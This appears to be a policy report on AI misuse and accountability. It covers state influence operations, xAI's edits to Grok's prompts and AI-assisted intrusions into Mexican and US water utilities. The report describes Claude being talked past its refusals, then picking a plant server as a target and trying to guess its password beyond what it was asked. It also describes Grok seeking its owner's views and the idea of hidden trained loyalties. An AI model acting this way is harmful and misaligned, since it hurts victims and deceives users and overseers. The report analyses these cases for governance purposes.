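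Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 tried to reach an audience in a different way. OpenAI called them "false fronts" because they worked through organisations and people that seemed independent. As Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Russian operators set up a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people, who apparently did not know who employed them and did the research in good faith. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own original work.

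The Russian operators used ChatGPT for other work, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under those names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

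The Malaysian operators invented their supporters and reporters and apparently found no real audience, whereas the operators of the false fronts used real researchers and editors, and some of their material spread. A few cases cannot establish a rule, but together with the radio station they suggest that access to a trusted outlet is still harder to obtain than text. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

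Real staff also make an operation harder to detect. A developer's filters have nothing to flag in an honest researcher's report, even if the person who commissioned it plans to use it as cover. It would be unfair to treat those researchers as participants, since their employer deceived them too.

### Who knew, who acted and which laws apply

If Anthropic is right, the company that sold the platform knew what it was for and who was paying for it. But DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports that a Turkish company has rejected the accusation and attributed it to a similarity of names. 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) names the company that issued the denial as BBS Teknoloji, while Anthropic named BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. These may be two different companies, or one company trying to distance itself.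 Anthropic wrote of "clear links" but has not published the documents that would let outsiders decide.

Malaysia has laws that might cover such a business. In March 2026 its police were using laws against undermining parliamentary democracy to investigate an alleged plot to topple the government. Anwar told parliament that a suspect had hired an international public relations firm to attack national institutions before the next election, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint's *Malaysia PM tells parliament of plot to destabilise government* (2026). But Malaysian police can do little about a company in Istanbul without Turkish help. The EU's ban on manipulative AI would probably not apply, because the seller and the targeted voters were outside the EU.

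**The client.** Nobody has publicly identified a client, and there may not have been one yet. The request for a million views need not have come from the prime minister's office. A supporter could have made it, or a seller who wanted an impressive demonstration. 12punto reported that Anthropic did not know who had financed the operation and had found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered it.

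A client in Malaysia would be much easier to prosecute than a seller in Turkey, but harder to find. Anthropic points out that buying influence as a service gives the client plausible deniability. The seller's invoices and messages would probably show who the client was, but no investigator is known to have them.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, could see the operation's requests, including those that Claude refused. It banned the account and published a list of the operation's domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts, which other companies can use to look for the same people. It did not disclose when the operation began or how long it lasted (Tjekdet, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can judge how quickly it reacted.

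Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, asked Anthropic for more information and was still waiting for a response by 23 November, Morden (2026) reported in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*. Only the Malaysian side of this exchange is public, and Anthropic may have good reasons for caution. American law may limit what it can give a foreign government without a formal legal request. Complying would also mean giving the Malaysian government records of an operation that promoted its own sitting prime minister. Still, Anthropic could explain any such reasons publicly without releasing the records.

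The social platform X could see how the accounts behaved after they went live, which Anthropic could not. But the operators had designed the accounts to evade X's detection systems, so it is unclear how much X knew. Anthropic did not report whether X had removed them. Since January 2025, Malaysia has required the largest social networks to hold a licence, which would give the MCMC some leverage over X if it has enough Malaysian users to need one.

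**The Malaysian authorities.** The MCMC denied any involvement the day after Anthropic reported that the operators had pursued a contract with the regulator, apparently without success. The MCMC said that such activity was not part of its mandate and that it was studying the report, according to Haizan (2026), in *Laporan Anthropic*. Politicians soon called for a joint investigation and stronger laws against electoral manipulation. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) linked their concern to the coming general election.

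Two months later the inquiry had made little progress. In a written reply to parliament on 17 November, the communications ministry said the MCMC would review Anthropic's information before deciding whether legal action was needed. The government was also drafting a bill on AI, with accountability among its stated aims, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026). Six days later an opposition member, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, complained that the deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, had repeated an answer from 11 November word for word. Morden reported that Teo replied, "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments."

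The MCMC has little excuse for waiting for Anthropic, because it can already follow up the published list of accounts, domains and hosting addresses with X and the hosting companies. It is also badly placed to lead this inquiry. The operators wanted it as a customer, and it reports to parliament through a minister who serves under the politician whose view count the operators set out to inflate. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing by the regulator or the government, but an independent inquiry would be more convincing, particularly if it cleared them.

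The Turkish authorities could probably do more than anyone else to establish the facts. They can find out who owns a company in Istanbul, settle the dispute over the name and obtain business records. Turkish data protection law may also cover a Turkish company's use of millions of foreign voter records. There is no public sign that any Turkish authority has acted, and Turkey has little political reason to act because the voters were Malaysian.

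### Company threat reports as a form of governance

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports of this kind. Nobody else could have written them, because a model's developer may see the operators choose their targets and write their material, while a social network usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. The Malaysian case also led a parliament to ask questions, though it got few answers.

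The reports are voluntary, however. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic (2025) said it discussed incidents publicly to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences, and planned to continue regularly, but it could change that plan. It also selects the cases, and describes those in the September 2026 report as the most notable and novel rather than typical. We therefore can't use the nine influence operations in one report to estimate how common such operations are or how many the company missed.

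Companies also have an interest in how these cases look, because a report that describes a sophisticated enemy and an early ban is good publicity for their safeguards. This does not make the findings false, but it is a reason to want someone else to check them. In the Central African case, the research group behind All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic found the Malaysian operation through its own systems and has named no outside group that confirmed the link to the Istanbul company, so that finding deserves less confidence.

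Each developer can see only how its own models are used. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The articles on the site did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. The promotional posts led investigators to the rest of the operation, which OpenAI placed at the lower end of Category Three. If the operators had written those posts with an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no record of them from which to trace the operation.

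Operators can also divide their work between models from different developers. Anthropic linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind the Social Research Center, according to Antoniuk. If both companies are right, Politology used Claude in one part of the world and ChatGPT in another, and each developer saw only part of its activity. Sharing technical indicators helps, but only among companies that choose to share and can act on what they receive.

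A developer's only real sanction is to ban the account. It cannot fine the seller or force the seller to name its clients, and the seller can try to open another account or switch to a different model. A wrongly named company may lose customers and has no hearing at which to contest the evidence. Neither side has what Bovens calls a forum. Malaysian members of parliament could question a deputy minister, but neither Anthropic nor the company in Istanbul had to answer them.

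Developers could fix part of this without new laws. Before naming a company, they could show their evidence to an independent investigator who is free to disagree publicly. They could also commit to answering the affected country's authorities by a fixed date, even if only to refuse and explain why.

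## How xAI's changes to Grok altered what it told the public

In the Malaysian case, a developer caught customers misusing its model and cut off their access. That safeguard offers no protection if the people slanting the answers work for the developer. The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also owns X, where users can tag Grok in a conversation and get a public reply. Three times in 2025, changes to Grok's instructions altered what it told the public, and each time xAI described the change as a mistake or a breach of its own rules.

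### February, May and July 2025

In February, an xAI employee added a line to Grok 3's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was part of Grok's search instructions (The Decoder, 2025), so it affected which sources Grok used to write an answer. Anyone who asked who spread misinformation on X could get an answer that looked like the result of an ordinary search but left out sources critical of xAI's owner and the US president.

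According to VentureBeat, a user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line. xAI did not hide Grok's prompt from users at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and said this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line by 23 February, after users complained. It has not disclosed when the employee added it, so outsiders don't know how long it was there. If one person can rewrite a chatbot's account of its owner unchecked, the company has a problem regardless of who that person is or where they used to work.

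The May change was cruder. On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that somebody is organising the extermination of white people there. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

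xAI did not name the person or explain exactly what they had changed. But it knew the time of the edit to within minutes, so it presumably had a log that also showed whose account had made it. Platformer noted that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok for political reasons. There is no public evidence that they did so here, and Grok often contradicted Musk, for example on immigration. An outside investigator with access to the log could probably have settled the question.

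Users noticed the May change because Grok raised the subject even with people who hadn't asked about South Africa. The edit might have lasted for weeks if Grok had raised it only in response to questions about the country.

There are several competing explanations for why Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler on 8 July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI had also added an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

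xAI later blamed something else. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, according to the apology in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update also made Grok draw on other users' posts even when these contained extremist views, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. It was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot. The public discovered the problem simply by reading Grok's posts, and xAI named nobody as responsible.

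Musk gave two further explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, according to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". All of these explanations could be partly true. Old instructions to imitate X users would do more damage in a model that had learned from a lot of hateful text. But outsiders could not test these explanations, because they had neither the model nor the instructions it was actually running on.

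### Why one edit reaches every user

The model receives the system prompt with every message, so once an employee saves a new version on the developer's servers, it applies to every user's next message. The developer does not have to retrain the model, and users do not have to install anything.

The Malaysian operators' fake accounts apparently never found a real audience. Grok, by contrast, had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, who came to it with their own questions (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

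Editing one prompt may not change every version of Grok. xAI keeps separate prompts for the bot on X, the website and other features, and in May the bot's prompt was edited. But xAI also adds its own text to the start of requests that reach Grok through other companies' software, so editing that text could affect products that do not carry Grok's name.

Nobody has measured whether any of the three changes altered what people believe. The persuasion experiments tested chatbots that argued a case, and participants could weigh the arguments. The May replies were so out of place that they probably convinced few people. An instruction like February's seems more likely to change beliefs, because users can't dispute a source they never see. But it would affect only the minority of users who ask about the subject it covers.

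### Why a change in training is harder to see

A prompt is written in ordinary language, so anyone who obtains two versions can compare them line by line and see what the developer changed. Training changes a model's parameters, which are billions of unlabeled numbers, so an outsider looking for a political slant has to put many questions to the old and new models and compare the answers. Even then, it may be impossible to tell whether the developer wanted the difference or whether it came from new data.

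Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, shows that a model can give slanted answers without being instructed to. When users asked it "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but was made by xAI, so it tried to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt, which Willison quoted, requiring Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Checking the earlier prompt for signs of favouritism would not have revealed this behaviour.

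A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to favour somebody only in rare circumstances that ordinary testing might never reproduce. Outsiders have little besides testing to rely on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies remained secretive about training data, and gave xAI no points for disclosing basic information about its models.

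However, an owner who wants a particular answer by the next morning will edit the prompt rather than retrain the model. Training takes longer and usually involves more people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. Its results are also hard to control, as Musk's complaint about the foundation model suggests.

### What xAI promised, and what it did

Someone got around xAI's review process to make the May edit to Grok's system prompt. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

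xAI did publish the prompts, which was more than most of its rivals did. Anthropic had published those for its own apps since August 2024, though without the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, found that the other seven disclosed nothing about the prompts of their deployed models.

The weakness became clear within two months. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the instruction xAI blamed for the July posts had never appeared in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and the faulty instructions had entered through a code update. Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live, which would prevent forgotten updates. To catch deliberate deception, outsiders would also need a tamper-evident record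 of the instructions the servers actually used.

Publication then seems to have stopped. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that its collection of prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025, though the Future of Life Institute dated the last update to December 2025. xAI was still using GitHub that September, when it updated the code for its coding agent and for X's feed. It is more likely that the public copy is out of date than that nobody changed Grok's prompts for ten months, since xAI had changed them several times in July 2025 alone. If so, xAI has broken its promise to let people review every change.

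The other two promises are harder to check from outside. Any new review xAI introduced in May did not stop the July code update. The round-the-clock monitoring team, if it existed by then, took most of a day to stop Grok from praising Hitler in public. xAI's first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), referred to action taken "since being made aware of the content", which suggests that somebody else noticed first. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The monitoring team may have been separate, but xAI has published nothing showing that it was larger.

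xAI has made unannounced changes elsewhere too. As their title indicates, DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that xAI's AI-written encyclopedia had stopped reviewing proposed edits without informing the public.

### What regulators did

European regulators had the clearest legal basis for acting. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including harm to elections and public debate. On 19 September 2025, the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land.

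The European Commission opened formal proceedings only on 26 January 2026, after users had got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before it built Grok into the platform. The risks listed cover illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to physical and mental health, but not political slant or changes to the prompt. The Commission had good reason to start with the images, since they did serious harm and are much easier to prove illegal. But the case may end without a ruling on what X owes its users when its chatbot's politics change overnight.

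The case was still undecided in early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that the law required X to include it, either as part of the service or as a related system. This seems right, because the duty to assess risks means little if a platform can leave out its own chatbot.

The Commission has fined X once under the DSA. That fine, €120 million in December 2025, was mainly over matters such as X's paid blue checkmarks, not Grok. X and Musk asked an EU court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). A larger penalty over Grok would probably meet the same resistance.

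The EU's AI Act offers a second route. xAI has signed the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice, under which developers include a model's system prompt in a report to regulators. Because the report shows the prompt at one point in time, it would be of little help with an edit that an employee makes and a colleague reverses the same day. The Act's ban on manipulation would also be hard to apply, since an authority would have to prove significant harm.

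### An editorial line or a duty to disclose

One view is that Musk is entitled to give Grok a political line, just as a newspaper's owner may choose what the paper supports. Every developer makes such choices. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, and people who dislike the values in them can use another chatbot. A neutral chatbot may not be possible, and if the law required one, an official would have to decide what counts as neutral.

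The opposing view is that Grok differs from a newspaper in what its readers know, so xAI may slant it but must tell users. A newspaper's readers all see the same front page, which rivals can criticise, whereas a chatbot answers people one at a time, usually in private. Musk also advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking".

These views conflict less than they seem to. The line about politically incorrect claims was in a public document, where anyone could object to it, which made it fairly close to an open editorial policy. Users could also read the February instruction, but only if they thought to look, and it removed evidence from answers presented as based on a search. xAI cannot easily defend that instruction as an editorial choice, because it disowned it. Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values".

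The First Amendment strongly protects Grok's owner from government orders about what to say. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it extended similar reasoning to social networks that select and rank posts, and rejected the idea that a state may correct a private speaker's political balance. Courts would probably strike down a law requiring Grok to be even-handed.

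Whether a chatbot's answers are speech at all is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett suggested that protection might weaken where an AI tool, rather than a person, makes the editorial decision. If so, a deliberate slant would have a better claim to protection than an accidental one, and xAI could more easily defend an instruction that Musk wrote than the July posts, which it says nobody intended.

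Courts have upheld some compulsory disclosure rules and blocked others. The government can require businesses to give customers plain facts that prevent deception, and the text of a prompt is arguably such a fact. But in 2024 X won a ruling from a federal appeals court that California probably could not force social networks to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. xAI could argue that a prompt is similar, as a kind of internal style guide. Consumer law looks like a safer basis. If a company promises to publish every change to its prompts and then stops, a regulator can pursue it for breaking the promise without taking a view on its politics.

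On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after the antisemitic posts, President Trump issued the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt.

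The order therefore supports much of both views. It leaves the private market alone, as the owner's side would want, but it treats a published prompt as a reasonable request from a customer. If disclosing prompts to federal agencies is practical, it is hard to see why disclosing them to the public would be too burdensome.

The order is a much weaker test of neutrality. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the president's opponents, and it names no comparable dogma on the right. The February instruction would clearly breach the order in a model sold to an agency, at least if users could not readily see it. But the instruction protected Trump from criticism, and the officials who would have to enforce the order work for him.

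## AI-assisted attacks on water systems

When an intruder uses a model to break into a water utility, normally not even the utility sees what the model wrote, whereas users caught xAI's mistakes because anyone could read Grok's answers. The best-documented case is an intrusion at the public utility that provides water and drainage to Monterrey, in northern Mexico. The details are public only because the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attacker's operation in late February 2026.

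### How far the Monterrey attacker got

The intrusion was part of a campaign against at least nine Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit asked Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment, to examine the part that involved the utility. *AI in the Breach* describes what Dragos found in more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

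The attacker used two commercial models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the software for it. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and summarised it in Spanish. Gambit found that just over 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands across the campaign, and that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

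The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it and gather information. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had planned to attack the plant or knew much about industrial equipment. Claude, unprompted, identified a server that passes data between the plant and the office, recognised it as a possible way into the plant's operational technology, and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the server's password.

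The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the operational technology, the equipment that runs the pumps and valves. The utility did lose office records. SOCRadar, a security company, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of vendors' bids.

An intruder with no known interest in water treatment tried to enter a water plant because a model had identified it as a target. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) argues that the intruder could not have found this route without AI, which is more than the evidence supports. Dragos says that mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer, and an experienced intruder would probably have recognised the server without help.

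According to Gambit, Claude at times questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write certain tools. But the attacker got past its safeguards in about 40 minutes. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a Bloomberg report that likewise describes Claude warning the user about malicious intent and eventually complying.

OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Yet Gambit found that the attacker had used OpenAI's technology to produce 2,597 reports on stolen data. Both accounts could be true if the models refused to help with hacking but agreed to summarise documents.

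Both developers banned the accounts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links the campaign to activity as late as June 2026, so the bans evidently did not end it. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The public therefore has to rely mainly on two firms that sell security, although the bans confirm that somebody had misused the accounts.

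### The July attacks and the August warning

In late July 2026, attackers reached industrial controllers at American water utilities over the internet. They changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, operate it. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure.

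The attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, but officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, published by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to running equipment by hand (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

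The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that attackers usually got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem.

On 19 August, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy joined the FBI, the EPA and CISA in issuing *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that targeted Siemens controllers and were disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and programs. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies thought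 the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing tools so they could cause disruption later.

The July attacks involved controllers made by Rockwell Automation, and the FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their warning about them. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* largely treats this warning and the August one as the same story. In August the agencies listed possible consequences, such as equipment damage and safety incidents, but did not report that any had happened. There is therefore no public evidence that AI caused any town to lose water pressure. The agencies also did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or name the model, so there is no particular developer to question.

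They did not name the August attackers either. A group called CyberAv3ngers, which analysts link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility for the July attacks. Nikita Shah, in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, considers Iran the likely culprit because the methods match earlier Iranian attacks, but doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the July ones. Shah adds that Iranian groups publicise and exaggerate their attacks to spread fear, so a claim of responsibility is weak evidence.

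Officials suspected Iran too, but President Trump said he did not think Iran had attacked, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026). In April, EPA (2026) and its partner agencies attributed an earlier campaign against water systems to Iranian-affiliated attackers.

According to Fixed Intel, OpenAI reported in October 2024 that accounts associated with CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT for reconnaissance and for help exploiting vulnerabilities. The July attackers may well have done the same, but nobody has shown that they did.

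### What AI added

They would hardly have needed it. In late 2023, attackers broke into a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and CyberAv3ngers claimed that attack as well. Gaudette, who heads intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that small utilities with internet-exposed controllers and default passwords were "very low-hanging fruit". The July attackers exploited much the same weaknesses almost three years after the Aliquippa attack.

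AI makes a bigger difference to an attacker who lacks time or specialist knowledge. At Monterrey, Claude identified the link to the plant within hours of getting into the office network. It also helped the attacker turn a basic program for controlling hacked machines into a professional-grade one within two days. Dragos estimates that developing such tools would traditionally take days or weeks. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security firm, told Axios that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before targeting it.

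*AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's threat-sharing body, WaterISAC, concludes that utilities have less time between a break-in and possible damage, and that more people are now able to attempt a break-in.

Ordinary defences can still work. Claude identified the Monterrey server's single password as the weakness, but that password stopped the attack. Dragos argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need to monitor their plant networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the argument is sound, because intruders may no longer need a month to carry out an attack, and a utility that takes a week to notice them could be too late.

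Dragos also found that the models available last winter gave attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial equipment. That finding may not hold for long, because much stronger models have appeared since, including one that Anthropic initially restricted to vetted organisations because of its hacking ability.

### A hijacked tool at Binance

The attacker at Monterrey supplied the AI, whereas the thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 used the victim's. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), security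 executive Ori Segal argued that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI.

A developer is much less likely to stop this kind of attack. Checking customers' identities doesn't help when the customer is a real company, and suspending the account would cut off the victim. The operator has more control, because it decides what the tool may reach and which actions need a person's approval. It also probably holds the best record of what happened. Unlike a malicious customer, it has a reason to preserve that record, though perhaps not to publish it.

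Water utilities could create the same problem for themselves. If a utility gave an AI assistant access to both its office network and its plant, an intruder who hijacked the assistant might not need to guess a password.

### What utilities had to do and report

Mexico had no general cybersecurity law at the time of the Monterrey intrusion. Its data protection law requires public bodies to secure personal records and to notify the people affected when a breach seriously harms their rights. These duties could cover stolen taxpayer files, but not a failed attempt to reach a water plant. Small Wars Journal says that water utilities depend heavily on municipal government for their security, and cites researchers who blame patronage and corruption in Mexico's security institutions and courts for holding back its cyber defences. A new reporting duty would achieve little if the authority receiving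 the reports did not want to act on them.

American law requires water systems to plan for cyber risks but sets few minimum security standards. Since 2018, systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. Axios reported that the EPA tried to require basic security measures during the Biden administration but rescinded the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

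Reporting an attack has also been largely voluntary under federal law. A 2022 statute requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA has completed the rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. The agency's 2024 draft would generally have exempted water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer. The five agencies' August 2026 warning only encouraged organisations to report suspicious activity, though it reminded some energy companies of existing duties.

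The EU's NIS2 directive is stricter. It requires medium-sized and large water suppliers to manage their security risks, including those from their own suppliers. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. A supplier of Monterrey's size would clearly fall under these rules, but the failed attempt on the plant might not count as a significant incident. Suppliers with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million are usually exempt.

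Both the EU and the US therefore tend to exempt the small utilities that are least able to defend themselves. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. CISA warned in July that attackers were targeting "water entities of all sizes", according to the security blog Breached.Company.

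A small utility can do some of what the agencies recommend, such as take its controllers off the public internet, set proper passwords and practise running the plant by hand. Once the controllers are disconnected, though, someone may have to drive out to a remote pump that staff used to adjust from the office. Other recommendations are unrealistic for a town with one part-time operator. The agencies advise owners of Siemens controllers to test every update in a separate environment before installing it, and to monitor their networks with specialised intrusion detection.

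If the law imposed the whole list on every town, many would produce little but paperwork. A short list of compulsory basics would do more good if a state or regional team helped small utilities carry it out. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support grew for both stricter oversight and more money after the July attacks. Unfunded standards would repeat the fight that the EPA lost, and utilities might leave default passwords in place if they received money without having to meet any standards.

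### Attackers, equipment makers and installers

The attackers bear the most blame and are the hardest to punish. The US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command in 2024 over the earlier attacks on water controllers, but the sanctions evidently did not deter whoever attacked in 2026. No one has identified the Monterrey attackers, so they cannot be sanctioned.

Equipment makers can reduce the damage by selling controllers that do not work until the owner sets a strong password, and by supplying security updates for as long as utilities are likely to use the equipment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings and security updates for most new connected products from December 2027. The Act will not fix the controllers already in use, which utilities keep for decades, often after the maker has stopped supporting them.

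The contractors who install the controllers deserve more attention. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next. The five agencies added that owners may not realise that a contractor's remote access has exposed their equipment. A town that paid a contractor to connect its pumps could reasonably assume that the contractor had set a password. The utility is still accountable to its residents, but a regulator that questioned only the utility would miss a contractor that may have made the same mistake in a dozen towns.

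### Should model developers be liable?

The Monterrey campaign is a fairly strong argument for holding developers liable. Claude had detected signs of malicious intent, yet the same attacker then ran thousands of commands. A bank that flagged a customer as a probable money launderer and then processed thousands of the customer's payments would have trouble claiming it didn't know. Victims usually cannot recover anything from an unknown hacker, and a developer can spread the cost through insurance and prices much more easily than a water utility can. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to find attackers' accounts before an outside firm does.

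However, the case would be difficult to prove. Dragos describes the techniques at Monterrey as well documented in public sources, so a claimant would have to show how much more harm the attacker did with Claude than they could have done without it. The utility's weak points also contributed. Courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's deliberate crime, though less so when the crime was foreseeable. AI developers publish reports about this kind of attack, so they could hardly deny that they foresee it.

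If liability depended on what a developer knew, companies might stop publishing those reports, monitor less and keep fewer records, to know as little as possible. They might also refuse more requests from defenders, whose work often looks like an attacker's. That would hurt small utilities that could use a model in place of a security consultant they cannot afford. Determined attackers could still switch to open-weight models.

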